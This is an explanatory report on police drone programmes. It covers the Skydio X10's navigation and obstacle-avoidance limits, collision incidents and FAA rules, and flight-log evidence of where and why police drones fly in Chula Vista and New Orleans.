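The X10 has a more capable route planner called Pathfinder, which Skydio (2026) describes in its operator manual for the docked version. Pathfinder starts with stored data on terrain, buildings, the FAA's height limits and any no-fly zones the department has drawn. It rules out the blocked areas, adds a buffer around buildings, and looks for a short route through the remaining space that stays at a constant height above the ground.

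A standard way to do such a search is the A* algorithm, which dates from 1968. It divides the map into points and gives each point n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the length of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining distance, such as the straight-line distance. The algorithm always extends the route with the lowest score. If h never overestimates the remaining distance, the first complete route the algorithm selects is the shortest. Textbooks classify this as artificial intelligence, but the software doesn't learn or use the cameras.

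A planned route is therefore only as reliable as the map. Skydio updates the terrain and building data every 6 to 12 months, so a department has to mark a new construction crane itself. Pathfinder does not route around wires or antennas, and it does not account for temporary flight restrictions, which the pilot must look up. The building data extend about 3 miles from the dock in each direction. Beyond that distance, the drone still follows the terrain, but Pathfinder no longer steers it around buildings.

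### Estimating position from cameras

Satellite positioning works poorly beside tall buildings and under bridges, which block or reflect the signals. The X10 can also estimate its position through visual-inertial odometry, which combines images from its six navigation cameras with readings from motion sensors.

Motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation. Software can add up the accelerations to get speed, and add up the speeds to get distance travelled, but small errors grow quickly. If the accelerometer has a constant error b, the position error after t seconds is:

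position error = ½ × b × t²

An acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared, about half a percent of gravity, puts the drone 2.5 metres off after 10 seconds and 90 metres off after a minute.

Cameras keep this drift in check. The software picks out distinctive points in an image, such as the corners of windows, and finds the same points in the next image. When the drone moves sideways, nearby points shift more than distant ones. The software then looks for the movement that best fits both the images and the motion sensors, by making this total as small as possible:

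Σ (observed pixel position − predicted pixel position)² + Σ (measured motion − predicted motion)²

Each term also has a weight that reflects how reliable the measurement is. The motion sensors supply the scale, because a single moving camera cannot tell a short movement past a model town from a long one past a real town. Some error still accumulates because each estimate builds on the previous one, but a good satellite fix can correct it.

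Skydio says the X10D, the military version of the X10, hovers to within 10 centimetres using cameras and 1 metre using satellites. Dronedesk's specification sheet, *Skydio X10*, lists the same figures for the ordinary X10. These figures apply to a drone hovering in little wind, so they don't measure how far the camera estimate would drift over a two-mile flight.

The pilot's screen shows the health of both methods. If one fails, the drone relies on the other. If both fail, it can no longer hold its position and begins an emergency landing, which the pilot can neither steer nor cancel.

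### Depth from paired cameras

A drone that has its position can still hit something that isn't on the map. To measure the distance to an object, software can compare images from two cameras a known distance apart. It finds the same spot in both images and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other, which engineers call the disparity. The distance is then:

Z = f × B / d

Z is the distance to the object, f is the focal length of the lens in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the disparity in pixels. A small mistake in the disparity, Δd, produces an error in the distance of approximately:

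ΔZ ≈ Z² / (f × B) × Δd

The error grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance quadruples the error. The table shows this for two cameras 20 centimetres apart, with a focal length of 500 pixels and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel. These values are illustrative and are not Skydio's specifications.

| Distance to object | Disparity | Error in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 20 pixels | 0.06 metres |
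| 10 metres | 10 pixels | 0.25 metres |
| 20 metres | 5 pixels | 1 metre |
| 40 metres | 2.5 pixels | 4 metres |

Neural networks can reduce the matching error, especially on plain walls where many spots look alike. They cannot change the geometry.

The software combines many such measurements into a three-dimensional grid around the drone and estimates how likely each cell is to contain something solid. It then chooses a path that stays clear of the occupied cells. On the X10, the pilot can set the clearance to about 26, 11 or 4 inches, or turn avoidance off. In the example, the error at 20 metres is larger than even the 26-inch clearance, but it shrinks as the drone gets closer to the obstacle, so the software can keep correcting the path.

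### How much room a drone needs to stop

The cameras have to find an obstacle while there is still room to brake. If the drone flies at speed v, takes t seconds to react and brakes at a rate a, it needs:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

A drone flying at 18.8 metres per second (42 miles an hour) with a delay of 0.2 seconds travels 3.8 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it travels another 35.3 metres before it stops, or about 39 metres in all. At that range the example cameras could misjudge the distance by nearly 4 metres, so the software would need to start braking more than 40 metres away.

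The X10's speed limits are consistent with this. Its top speed is 20 metres per second, but only 16 with obstacle avoidance on, and 8 when it relies on its own lamps at night. With the same delay and braking, it would need 44 metres to stop from its top speed, 29 metres from the daytime avoidance limit and 8 metres from the night limit, nearly three-quarters less than in daytime.

The 0.2-second delay is an assumption, but it is reasonable because it allows time for two images and a little processing. The infrared version of the lamps flashes 12.5 times a second, in step with the navigation cameras, so a new image arrives every 0.08 seconds.

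### What the cameras miss

Skydio has a commercial reason to promote the X10's autonomy and a legal reason to warn customers about its limits, so its warnings are more useful evidence than its promotional claims. The warnings don't include how often each failure happens.

Thin objects are a known weakness. Skydio's *Safety and Operating Guide* tells pilots to stay away from power lines, thin branches, chain link fences and anything else less than half an inch across, and the company's warranty does not cover crashes into them. Much of the problem is how small these objects appear in the image. With the example lens, a half-inch wire 20 metres away is about a third of a pixel wide. It fills a whole pixel only at about 6.5 metres, and to stop within that distance the example drone would have to be flying at 7 metres per second or less. A wire that runs parallel to the line between two cameras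 is harder still, because every part of it looks the same and the software cannot tell which spots match.

Near glass or still water, the cameras pick up whatever is reflected in the surface or lies behind it, so the software may calculate the distance to a tree reflected in a window instead of the distance to the window. Skydio warns that obstacle avoidance may work less well near such surfaces when they are more than 23 inches wide. A low sun can also temporarily blind the navigation cameras.

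Skydio says its obstacle avoidance also covers only stationary objects. The company tells pilots to keep the drone away from moving cars, animals and other aircraft.

Darkness and rain matter more for police work, because avoidance can be off altogether in those conditions. A Skydio study of 1,779 police flights in late 2024 found that 58% of flights by round-the-clock agencies took place overnight, according to DroneDJ's *Skydio DFR study shows why police rely on drones*. Skydio says in a brochure that the X10 can "navigate autonomously in the dark", but this requires NightSense, a pair of lamps that light the surroundings for the navigation cameras. Without the lamps, the drone's night mode turns avoidance off.

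Even departments that have the lamps may not use them for the whole trip. NightSense limits the drone to 18 miles an hour, so Skydio lets administrators set it to turn off automatically while Pathfinder flies the drone to a call. This also disables obstacle avoidance, leaving the drone dependent on the stored map. An X10 flying to a call at night may therefore be using less AI than one flying in daylight. Most towns have little to hit at 200 feet, so this is a reasonable trade for speed, but a new crane or mast would be a serious hazard.

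Skydio says the X10 flies "with obstacle avoidance disabled" in rain. Skydio's *Dock for X10D*, a data sheet for the military version's dock, gives the rain limit as a quarter of an inch an hour. Pilots must also turn NightSense off in rain, so on a wet night they fly without its lamps or obstacle avoidance.

Losing the radio link is less serious, because the X10 calculates its routes on board. The drone can use a direct radio link, with a range of up to 7.5 miles in ideal conditions, or the mobile phone network. If it loses contact, it hovers for a time set by the department, up to three minutes, and then flies back. It can follow a Pathfinder route, retrace its path, or climb to a set height and go straight home. Retracing the path requires obstacle avoidance, so it isn't available in the rain. During this part of the flight, the drone flies without a pilot but follows instructions that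 people chose beforehand.

### Why avoiding a wall is different from avoiding an aeroplane

A light aeroplane flying at 120 miles an hour and a drone flying at 36 approach each other head-on at about 70 metres per second, so they are 700 metres apart ten seconds before they meet. At that distance, the example cameras would measure a disparity of about a seventh of a pixel, which is less than their matching error. The calculated depth error is then larger than the distance, so the depth formula no longer gives a meaningful answer.

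So the X10's obstacle cameras are no substitute for detect and avoid systems. X10 pilots avoid other aircraft mainly by using the ADS-B receiver that the waiver requires. The map shows aircraft within 6 nautical miles and below 3,000 feet if they broadcast their position, and an alarm sounds when one enters an alert zone whose size the pilot can set. The pilot must then move the drone out of the way.

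### Following a person or vehicle

Bry said in the TBPN interview that users can click on a person or vehicle and the drone will track it. Software of this kind usually works in a loop:

1. A neural network, trained on many labelled pictures, finds the people and vehicles in each video frame and draws a box around each one.
2. The pilot selects one of the boxes.
3. The software predicts where that box will be in the next frame from its recent speed and direction.
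4. It compares the prediction with the new boxes and picks the best match by position and appearance.
5. It turns the camera, and if necessary moves the drone, to keep the target in the picture.

The drone also needs to estimate roughly where the target is on the ground. Over flat land, the horizontal distance to the target is the drone's height divided by the tangent of the camera's angle below the horizon. From 200 feet (61 metres), a target 30 degrees below the horizon is about 106 metres away. A one-degree error in the angle shifts that estimate by about 4 metres, which can be more than the width of a traffic lane.

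Machine learning is hard to avoid here, because nobody can write a rule that picks out every car from every angle. The typical failures also differ from those of navigation. If a white van passes under a bridge and two white vans come out, the software may follow the wrong one. An operator watching the video might notice, or might make the same mistake. Recognising a van is also much easier than establishing whose it is, which takes a number plate or other evidence.

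The Appeal reported that the drones can follow "a single vehicle across an entire city", which is plausible on ordinary streets. The X10 can fly for up to 40 minutes, so at 36 miles an hour it could cover 12 miles in 20 minutes and still have time to return, if the radio or phone signal lasts. On a fast road, a car going 60 miles an hour gains a mile every four minutes on a drone flying at its top speed of 45, though a zoom lens can keep the car in view for a while.

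### What the pilot decides

On a typical X10 flight, the pilot decides whether to launch, where to go, whom or what to watch and how far to zoom in. The software handles the route, keeps the aircraft balanced and flies it home. It also starts a return when the battery runs low and can release a parachute if the drone falls. Pilots can overrule some of these actions. For example, they can delay a low-battery return, but Skydio holds them responsible if the drone then crashes.

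When the drone reaches its destination, control returns to the pilot. Skydio tells pilots to stay at their station during a flight and forbids them to use generative AI tools such as ChatGPT to launch or fly a drone. It also expects them to check the weather, the airspace and the drone before each launch, including turning the propellers in front of the dock's camera to look for cracks. These checks are hard to fit into the advertised launch time of 20 seconds, unless staff make them before a call comes in.

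The decision to launch is the one most likely to be automated. CJTTEC describes autonomous launches, usually triggered by an outside sensor such as a gunshot detector, in which the drone flies to the location with "minimal human intervention". The detector then influences where police cameras go, and a false alarm can send a drone to an innocent person's street however reliably the drone avoids trees.

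EFF describes a shift "from human-operated aerial surveillance to AI-based autonomous drone use", while the FAA calls these flights "semi-autonomous". The FAA's term is more accurate for most flights today because a person still chooses the destination and the target. EFF is right about the direction of change, and its description fits the trip to the scene fairly well, though much of the automation on that trip comes from satellite positioning and a stored map. Following a target is the function that depends most on machine learning, and it usually starts when a person clicks on someone.

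### One pilot, several drones

Las Vegas police were the first of Skydio's police customers to get an exception to the FAA's usual limit of one drone per pilot. Their approval, announced in September 2025, lets one pilot fly up to four X10s at once. Skydio's *We’ve helped our customers secure 160+ FAA waivers* lists it as a Part 107 waiver, not the Part 91 waiver that most departments hold.

*The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, a post by Player and Stoltz on Skydio's site, lists 14 approvals to fly several drones per pilot that were in place by March 2026. Thirteen belong to police and sheriff's departments, including the police in New York, San Francisco, Oklahoma City and Redmond, Washington. The other belongs to the New York Power Authority, an electricity utility. Skydio counted more than 1,100 public safety agencies with Part 91 waivers at the time, and 13 is only about 1% of that number.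 The list covers Skydio's customers, and departments that fly other makes may have similar approvals.

The number has probably risen since. Player and Stoltz wrote that the FAA had created a faster process for these waivers that month, and 12 of the 14 approvals came through at once. Zoldi, also writing in March, reported that the FAA was still reviewing police requests case by case. Both accounts may be true if the agency now has a standard form but still examines each application.

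To get approval, a department has to show that one person can supervise several aircraft safely. Skydio's system gives the pilot less flying to do. One screen shows a map and live video from every drone, and the pilot can take manual control of any of them with a click. Another click makes all the drones pause, return or descend, for example if a helicopter approaches. The software can also pause a flight when two drones come too close to each other, though this feature is still in testing and pilots can override it.

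Player and Stoltz's police examples are modest, since only one drone at a time needs close attention. In one, a pilot sends a fresh drone to replace one with a low battery, which is a real need because 17% of calls in Skydio's 2024 study took more than one flight. In the other, a pilot answers a new call while the previous drone flies itself home.

Four separate emergencies would be much harder. Suppose each drone needs the pilot's full attention for 60% of its flight, and the busy periods fall at random. With two drones, both would need attention 36% of the time, and with four, at least two would need it 82% of the time. Software that flies perfectly would not solve this, because the pilot is busy watching the video.

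The FAA has gone further where the flying is more predictable. In July 2026 it gave Skydio a Part 107 waiver that lets one pilot run up to 20 drones. The drones must normally follow preplanned routes inside a controlled site or along a right of way, and they may not hover over bystanders. These limits suit power station inspections, but a police drone goes wherever the caller is and often has to hover over people there.

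## Collision risk: incident records and the proposed national rule

Nobody knows how often US police drones crash or nearly hit other aircraft. Departments with waivers do not send routine reports to the FAA, and their total flight hours are unknown. The available evidence consists of individual incidents, voluntary reports from pilots and a few federal counts.

### A police drone and a Cessna

The most detailed investigation of a police drone hitting an aeroplane is the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Mid-air collision*. On 10 August 2021, police in York Region, near Toronto, were looking for someone who might be armed. An officer was hovering a DJI drone at 400 feet, in line with a runway at Buttonville airport and 1.2 nautical miles from it. A Cessna 172 carrying a student and an instructor flew into the drone at about 65 knots. They felt a solid impact, suspected they had hit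 a bird and landed safely. The collision destroyed the drone and damaged the Cessna's engine cowling and carburettor air box, but hurt nobody.

Several safeguards had failed. The drone pilot knew that the flight needed authorization but did not request it because colleagues were waiting for the video. The department had asked DJI to unlock its drones, so the screen showed no prompt about authorization. When investigators later asked to fly at 400 feet in the same spot, controllers refused and told them to ask for 100 feet. The officer who had agreed to watch the drone had no training for the job and was looking at the video on a television.

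The drone had an ADS-B receiver, but the Cessna wasn't broadcasting, so the receiver gave no warning. The drone pilot was also filming, listening to two radios and answering questions, and the investigators concluded that he was probably too busy to notice the aeroplane. The Cessna's crew were scanning the sky, but a small black drone hovering in front of a built-up area is very hard to see.

The FAA's height limits for shielded flights address this danger. At 200 feet, the drone would have been about 200 feet below the Cessna. But the limits work only if pilots obey them, and the York pilot broke the rules on an urgent call, the kind DFR programmes exist to answer. After the collision, York's police required an observer on every operational flight, whereas the FAA has moved away from requiring observers. York's observer was untrained, so the collision is weak evidence of how well a trained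 one would have done.

The outcome could have been worse if the drone had hit the windscreen. The investigators cited Canadian tests in which a 2.6-pound drone did much more damage to airliner windscreens than a 4-pound bird. The Skydio X10 weighs nearly twice as much as the test drone. But the tests used speeds of at least 140 knots, and an impact at that speed has more than four times the energy of one at 65 knots.

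### Two drone fires in Brooklyn

New York's police have had at least two drone fires since 2025. On 12 May 2025 a Skydio X10 from the city's DFR programme caught fire on the roof of a Brooklyn police station, and officers put it out with an extinguisher. Adam Bry of Skydio blamed a worn battery connector and said it was the first such failure in hundreds of thousands of customer flights, according to DroneXL (2025). Skydio then identified early signs of connector wear in its flight data and began contacting customers whose drones showed them.

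The second fire occurred in June 2026, when the battery of a police drone ignited after the drone fell near the entrance to a World Cup fan zone in Brooklyn Bridge Park. It fell at about 9:40 p.m., while the zone was still open, but nobody was hurt. The police told the Brooklyn Eagle that the drone "had a malfunction", but Skydio said the flight logs contained no evidence of a safety malfunction that could have caused the crash. The cause was still undetermined when the newspaper published its report. Skydio has the best data on both incidents but also the most to lose from an unfavourable finding.

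Smaller incidents become public largely by chance. An officer told DroneXL (2025) about an X10 that lost its connection and made an emergency landing on a roof. DroneXL (2025) also reported that another New York police drone nearly hit a loose balloon at a protest that October. Neither ADS-B In nor the drone's obstacle avoidance could reliably prevent such a collision, because the balloon broadcast no position and was moving.

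### What the federal records count

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated 37 drone incidents in the United States between 2006 and October 2024 and determined that five were collisions with crewed aircraft. These figures appear in *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. *NTSB determines helicopter likely struck drone*, a 2020 article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), had already counted six collisions. Its count included "highly probable" collisions as well as confirmed ones, which may explain the difference.

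Neither total separates police drones from private ones. In the best-known case, a private operator deliberately flew a drone beyond visual line of sight in 2017 and it hit an Army helicopter, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Says Operator Flew Small Drone Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (2017). In July 2026, a drone hit a Los Angeles police helicopter during a brush fire and forced it to land with minor damage, according to Police1's *Drone crashes into LAPD helicopter as first responders fight brush fire* (2026).

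Reported sightings are far more numerous but less reliable. AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans*, which covers an earlier GAO report, puts the total at more than 6,000 since 2014. In most cases, FAA officials could not verify that a small drone was involved.

NASA collects confidential reports from pilots of both drones and crewed aircraft. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) contains 50 of them, and 20 describe a conflict, near miss or possible collision between a crewed aircraft and a drone or unidentified object. Crewed pilots filed 18 of the 20, and only two of them changed course to avoid the drone. A flight instructor near Indianapolis saw a drone for two or three seconds before it disappeared under the wing. Drone pilots filed the other two reports after encountering low-flying helicopters, and both moved their drones out of the way or landed them. One did so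 when the helicopter "came into view", but a police pilot at an indoor desk would not get that warning.

Seven of the 50 reports involve government drones. In four of these, the pilot lost control of the drone or lost its radio link, and in another a flight instructor had to avoid a government drone descending towards an airport. Some of the seven may be police drones, but readers cannot tell which because NASA removes identifying details. The reports are voluntary, and NASA warns that they cannot show how common a problem is. NASA also tells people not to use its *UAS Form* for accidents, though a few crashes still appear in the set.

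Waiver holders must also report close encounters and losses of control to the FAA, but the agency's public table of waivers does not include those reports.

### Why an accident count is not a rate

An accident rate is a number of accidents divided by the amount of flying:

accident rate = accidents / flight hours

Without the flight hours, two fires could mean that drones are dangerous or that they are very safe. Police in New York, which publishes more drone data than most cities, reported 2,595 drone operations in the first three months of 2026, including 2,075 DFR launches (DroneXL, 2026). At that pace, the department would have flown about 13,000 operations from April 2025 to June 2026, and two fires would amount to one per 6,500 operations.

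The city reports operations rather than flight hours, though, and some operations last much longer than others. The rate is about six fires per 10,000 flight hours if the average operation lasts 15 minutes, and about two if it lasts 45. The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only two fires. A standard 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about one fire in 1,800 operations to one in 54,000. The true count may also be higher, because this one includes only fires that reporters heard about.

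Mid-air collisions are rarer and even harder to measure. At Axon's estimate of one DFR flight every 30 seconds, US agencies make about a million flights a year. If the underlying risk were three collisions per million flights, the chance of a year with none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. A year without a collision therefore could not rule out, with 95% confidence, a risk slightly below three per million.

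The FAA could fill in the missing hours by collecting the monthly flight totals that departments already keep, then use them to calculate a national rate. Another approach is to measure drone traffic from the ground. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2021), which a group of universities produced for the FAA, used sensors near airports to pick up the Remote ID signals that drones broadcast. This method would miss some flights because, as a researcher told GAO, the range of these signals varies greatly between devices.

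### What GAO found about avoiding collisions

Congress ordered the GAO study in 2024 to find out how drones can detect and avoid crewed aircraft at low altitude. GAO staff reviewed FAA plans and waiver data, visited a test area near Dallas, and interviewed 25 organizations, including pilots' groups, Skydio and the police in Irving, Texas. GAO chose the organizations for their knowledge of the subject, so their answers are not a representative survey. The study does not estimate how likely a collision is.

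It found that most BVLOS waivers rely on ADS-B In. Every available method has weaknesses, according to the people GAO interviewed:

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B In | Finds broadcasting aircraft miles away | Misses all others, and hills can block the signal |
| Cameras | Can find aircraft that are not broadcasting | Can mistake birds for aircraft, and clouds interfere |
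| Microphones | Can find aircraft that are not broadcasting | Pick up wind and road noise |
| Ground radar | Works day and night | Short range and hard to move |

Gliders, balloons, crop dusters, some helicopters and some military jets might not broadcast their position. The FAA can also let police aircraft switch off their signal on sensitive missions, so a police drone might be unable to detect its own department's helicopter. Hudson (2018), in *Police drone operator*, reports that a police drone pilot in Britain feared a collision with an F-15 fighter, and that safety experts admitted there might be no way to alert police drone operators to military flights.

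Detection is also one-sided, because a private pilot won't see a police drone on the cockpit traffic display. The FAA generally bars drones from transmitting ADS-B, since so many signals could overload the frequencies that crewed aircraft use. General Aviation News' *The Sky is Getting Crowded* (2026) calls this unseen traffic the real challenge for private pilots.

Officials at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent agency, told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid aircraft. Most police waiver holders have no other detection equipment and rely on flying low to avoid other aircraft. GAO did not test how well this works.

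The FAA wants all aircraft, including drones, eventually to share their positions electronically, and it plans to have the first version around 2035. GAO found that the agency had not set out the specific steps or technical milestones for including drones. FAA officials said they had limited resources and were using them for the new drone rule and for waivers. GAO's only recommendation was that the FAA define those steps, including who will do what, the costs and the milestones. The Department of Transportation agreed, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

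### How Part 108 would change the system

The FAA proposed Part 108 on 7 August 2025. It would set standing rules for routine BVLOS flights, so operators who met them would no longer need individual waivers. A companion rule, Part 146, would cover outside companies that provide services to drone operators.

GAO's account of the proposal suggests that a police department flying under Part 108 would have to do more than a shielded waiver requires. Its drones would need detect-and-avoid technology as well as Remote ID. The department would have to track and record each drone's position and altitude throughout the flight. Operators would also have to send the FAA safety monitoring data, which could finally make it possible to calculate an accident rate.

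It is less clear whether or when police would have to move to the new system. A June 2025 executive order called for a rule that served both commercial and public safety flights, but a waiver issued in late 2026 could run until late 2030. The drone industry's trade group, AUVSI, has asked the FAA to specify how existing waiver holders would make the switch. If police could choose, they might still prefer the shielded waiver because it requires less equipment and reporting.

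### When crewed aircraft would have to yield

Drones must currently give way to all other aircraft. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, describes how the proposal would change that for drones flying under Part 108:

| Crewed aircraft | Which one yields |
|---|---|
| Broadcasting through ADS-B or another approved device | Drone |
| Not broadcasting, but arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport | Drone |
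| Not broadcasting, but in the controlled airspace around busy airports (Class B or C) | Drone |
| Not broadcasting, but over the most densely populated areas | Drone |
| Not broadcasting, in most other places | Crewed aircraft |

These exceptions would cover many big-city police flights, so the change would matter more in suburbs, small towns and farmland. A police drone flying under today's waiver would still have to give way everywhere.

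Private pilots object mainly that they cannot yield to drones they cannot see. The York collision supports them, since two people were looking out of the Cessna and neither saw a drone directly ahead. AOPA wants to keep the existing right-of-way rules, which are based on how easily each aircraft can manoeuvre, and to require BVLOS drones to detect all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. Hang glider and paraglider pilots told the FAA that drones are faster and more agile than their own aircraft. The FAA had doubts about a similar proposal from its advisory committee in 2022, because some aircraft that would have to yield might be unable to.

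Crop-dusting pilots have a particular interest in collision risk because they fly at the same heights as drones. AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* reports that 20% of operators had at least one unsafe encounter with a drone in 2025, up from 11% in 2023. The figure comes from a trade association and measures the share of operators affected, not encounters per flight.

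Drone companies reply that ADS-B In already gives them miles of warning, and that extra sensors would make a drone heavier and therefore more dangerous in a collision. The weight argument is reasonable for delivery drones that cover a wide area, but weaker for police drones, which fly from fixed docks. Police could use radar on the ground instead, although it costs money and covers a limited area.

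Some commenters told the FAA that the only workable answer was to require low-flying crewed aircraft to broadcast their positions, according to Unmanned Airspace, a drone traffic news site. The FAA's compromise is to let any pilot keep the right of way by carrying a cheap portable transmitter. Prototypes exist, but government tests in 2024 found that the signal could be weakened by where a transmitter was placed in the cockpit, which way it faced and the aircraft's structure. Some pilots also object to being tracked. Until such devices are widely available and reliable, the right-of-way change would do more to determine fault after a collision than to prevent one.

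The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026 and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July. Congress had set a deadline of 7 December, but the rule was still under review the next morning, according to Ryan's *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). AUVSI urged the government to publish the rule, saying that operators had built their plans around the deadline, while AOPA has called for a revised proposal first. The FAA plans to keep issuing individual waivers until a final rule is in place.

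## What the drones are sent to: evidence from flight logs

Software fills in part of a police drone's flight log, and people fill in the rest. In New Orleans, the system automatically records details such as the pilot, take-off address and duration. After landing, the pilot can use a form in Skydio's app to record the type of incident, whether the drone arrived before officers and how it helped, according to the New Orleans Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones) Annual Report*. The time and place of a flight are therefore fairly reliable, but the stated purpose is whatever an officer or dispatcher wrote.

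Chula Vista keeps one database of flight paths and another for its public dashboard of call types. According to the Chula Vista Police Department's *Drone Program* page, both rely partly on manual data entry, and the public figures may differ from the actual flights.

There is no national register of police drone flights. The closest substitute is a collection of public logs from 196 agencies, which the data firm AH Datalytics describes in *About the data*. What the public can see depends largely on which company hosts the log:

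| Where the log appears | Agencies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Skydio dashboards | 102 | Flights by other makers' drones |
| Flock Aerodome dashboards | 68 | Older flights |
| AirData logs | 20 | Length of each flight |
| Motorola portals | 5 | Older flights, at two of the five agencies |
| San Francisco's open data site | 1 | Time of day |

Flock's dashboards have the most detail, including the type of call, its priority, a case number and the block. Agencies decide which flights to publish. Some agencies list an incident type as the reason for a flight, some cite a statute and some leave the reason blank. AH Datalytics publishes no national totals, because an increase would mostly reflect more agencies starting to publish.

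### Ten thousand flights over Chula Vista

Dhruv Mehrotra and Jesse Marx published the most detailed study of a city's flight log in WIRED magazine in 2024. They analysed nearly 10,000 Chula Vista flights from July 2021 to September 2023. The records contained 22.3 million coordinates, more than 2,200 per flight, enough to trace each path closely. They tried to match each flight to a 911 call and identified the census blocks it had crossed. Reason's *Police Flew Drones Over One California City Nearly 20,000 Times* summarises their findings.

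The vast majority of flights matched a call. About 10% had no stated purpose and no call that could explain them. Nearly 400 flights never came within half a mile of any call from the previous half hour. Some of these may have had good reasons, since Chula Vista also uses drones in investigations, and an officer can request one long after the original call. The public record doesn't show which flights those were.

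For another 498 flights, about 5%, the reason given was "unknown problem." Sergeant Anthony Molina said in Government Technology's *Drone Cops* that dispatchers use this code when, for example, a caller screams and says nothing else. Such calls can be among the most urgent a department gets. Molina said the department had begun changing its labels because this one confused the public.

The department withheld the reason for other flights. CBS 8, a San Diego television station, obtained records of 8,883 flights between January 2022 and mid-February 2024. Police had labelled 11% of them, nearly 1,000 flights, "protected call type". They declined to explain the label because of a pending lawsuit over access to drone video.

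### Serious calls and minor ones

WIRED found that Chula Vista's drones went to nearly half of all incidents with a reported armed person and about a quarter of incidents related to violent crime. They also went to calls about shoplifting, vandalism and loud music. The Marshall Project (2023) reported that in one week of July 2023, police launched drones for robberies and assaults, but also for public indecency and welfare checks.

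WIRED's figures for armed people and violent crime are shares of incidents that got a drone, not shares of flights. Calls about armed people are uncommon, so drones can attend half of them and still spend most of their time on other things. In Government Technology's analysis of the city's data, the most common reasons for a flight were:

- a disturbance involving a person (nearly 12%)
- a mental health evaluation (6%)
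- domestic violence (5%)
- a welfare check (3%)
- a person down (3%)

These five reasons account for only 29% of flights, so most flights were for a long list of less common reasons. CBS 8's records included 42 flights for arson and two for homicide.

The shares also depend on how an analyst groups the codes. By EFF's reading of the city's dashboard, more than 20% of flights were for welfare checks or mental health crises, about twice the 9% in Government Technology's list. The periods differ, and EFF may have combined several codes. CBS 8 put general disturbances at 17%, but "disturbance" is a vague category that could cover a shouting match or the start of a serious assault. It is safe to conclude that violent crime is a minority of the work, but not that the rest is trivial.

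Even the share of all calls that get a drone is uncertain. WIRED put it at about 7%, and Government Technology at 5% for 2023. Both figures imply roughly 4,500 drone responses a year, so the two publications probably counted the department's total calls differently.

The programme has slowed since then. The Chula Vista Police Department (2026) announced that it had passed 25,000 missions on 8 May 2026, after reaching 10,000 in March 2022 and 20,000 in July 2024. The average fell by more than a third, from about 360 missions a month between March 2022 and July 2024 to about 230 a month after that. Molina had said the department was cutting back on the calls it answered because of privacy concerns, which may explain part of the drop. Staffing or equipment could also have contributed.

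### Why the west side sees more drones

WIRED found that drones spent 10 times longer above a typical block on Chula Vista's west side, which is largely working class and immigrant, than above one on the east side. The police replied that drones go where the 911 calls come from, and WIRED's analysis confirmed that this was "largely the case".

The department says the western part of the city covers about 30% of the area and produces about 70% of priority calls, which works out to about 5.4 times as many per square mile as in the east. That is a large part of a tenfold gap, but the comparison is rough because drones also answer lower-priority calls and WIRED measured time above blocks, not square miles.

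To separate call volume from a choice to watch some areas more, an analyst could split the time into parts:

drone time over an area = (calls × share of calls that get a drone × minutes per response) + time on other flights

"Other flights" include those passing through on the way elsewhere and those not prompted by a call. Only the number of calls is outside the department's control. Suppose the west makes 700 calls and the east 300. If police send a drone to 7% of calls in both areas, the west gets 49 visits and the east 21, a ratio of 2.3 due entirely to the difference in calls. If police send drones to only 3.5% of calls in the east, their decisions double the ratio to 4.7.

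Those decisions could still be reasonable if the western calls were more serious or closer to a launch site. The analyst would therefore need to compare similar calls, for example with a logistic regression:

log-odds that police send a drone = a + b × west + effects of call type, priority, hour and distance from the launch site

"West" is 1 for a western call and 0 for an eastern one. If b is close to zero, police treat similar calls alike. If b is clearly positive, they favour the west for some reason the other factors do not capture. Estimating b requires data on calls that got no drone and on whether one was available, which a flight log alone does not contain. The analyst would also need to compare how long drones stayed at similar scenes.

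Even if b were zero, the calls themselves might be unfair, since people may report some neighbours more readily than others. Police can also be biased when many of their stops begin with 911 calls. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) examined 34,009 pedestrian stops in New York from 2018 to 2020 and found that 62% began with a 911 call, but it still attributed the city's racial disparity primarily to bias in police action.

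Simpler comparisons elsewhere have the same problem. *Imagining Meaningful Surveillance Tech Policy Implementation Through Real-World Research* (Kaye, 2025) reports that 172 of 189 police drone calls (91%) in Portland, Oregon, were east of the Willamette River, where the city's poorest residents are concentrated. But most of Portland lies east of the river, so that figure means little without the share of all police calls that came from there. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, The Rapidian reviewed nearly 250 flights and found that police flew drones disproportionately in neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic and low-income residents.

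EFF considers the police argument that drones follow the calls a justification for over-surveilling neighbourhoods that make more of them. This is a fair point about who bears the burden of surveillance, because most people under a flight path did not call the police. But it is a separate complaint from discrimination, and better data on dispatch decisions would not settle it.

### Blank forms in New Orleans

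Police in New Orleans made 916 drone flights in 2025, about a third of them from one address in the French Quarter. The programme was conventional, with ten pilots, and in August 2026 the department was still preparing to add DFR in the French Quarter. The logs are therefore evidence of how police use drones in general, not of the effects of automated dispatch.

Truthout reviewed 2025 logs obtained by Eye on Surveillance, a local campaign group, and reported in an article co-published with The Appeal that police had "overwhelmingly" sent drones to minor incidents. One entry described a person who was "involved in a disturbance with the hot dog guy" and then fled. Two concerned a "Black female" causing a disturbance on or near Bourbon Street, and several involved homeless people or people with mental illness. *Policy & Data Review of NOPD Drone Usage*, which Romero and Whittington (2026) presented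 to a city council committee on 31 August, includes another entry for a "homeless person blocking the sidewalk". Edith Romero is an organizer with Eye on Surveillance, and Sarah Whittington is advocacy director of the ACLU of Louisiana.

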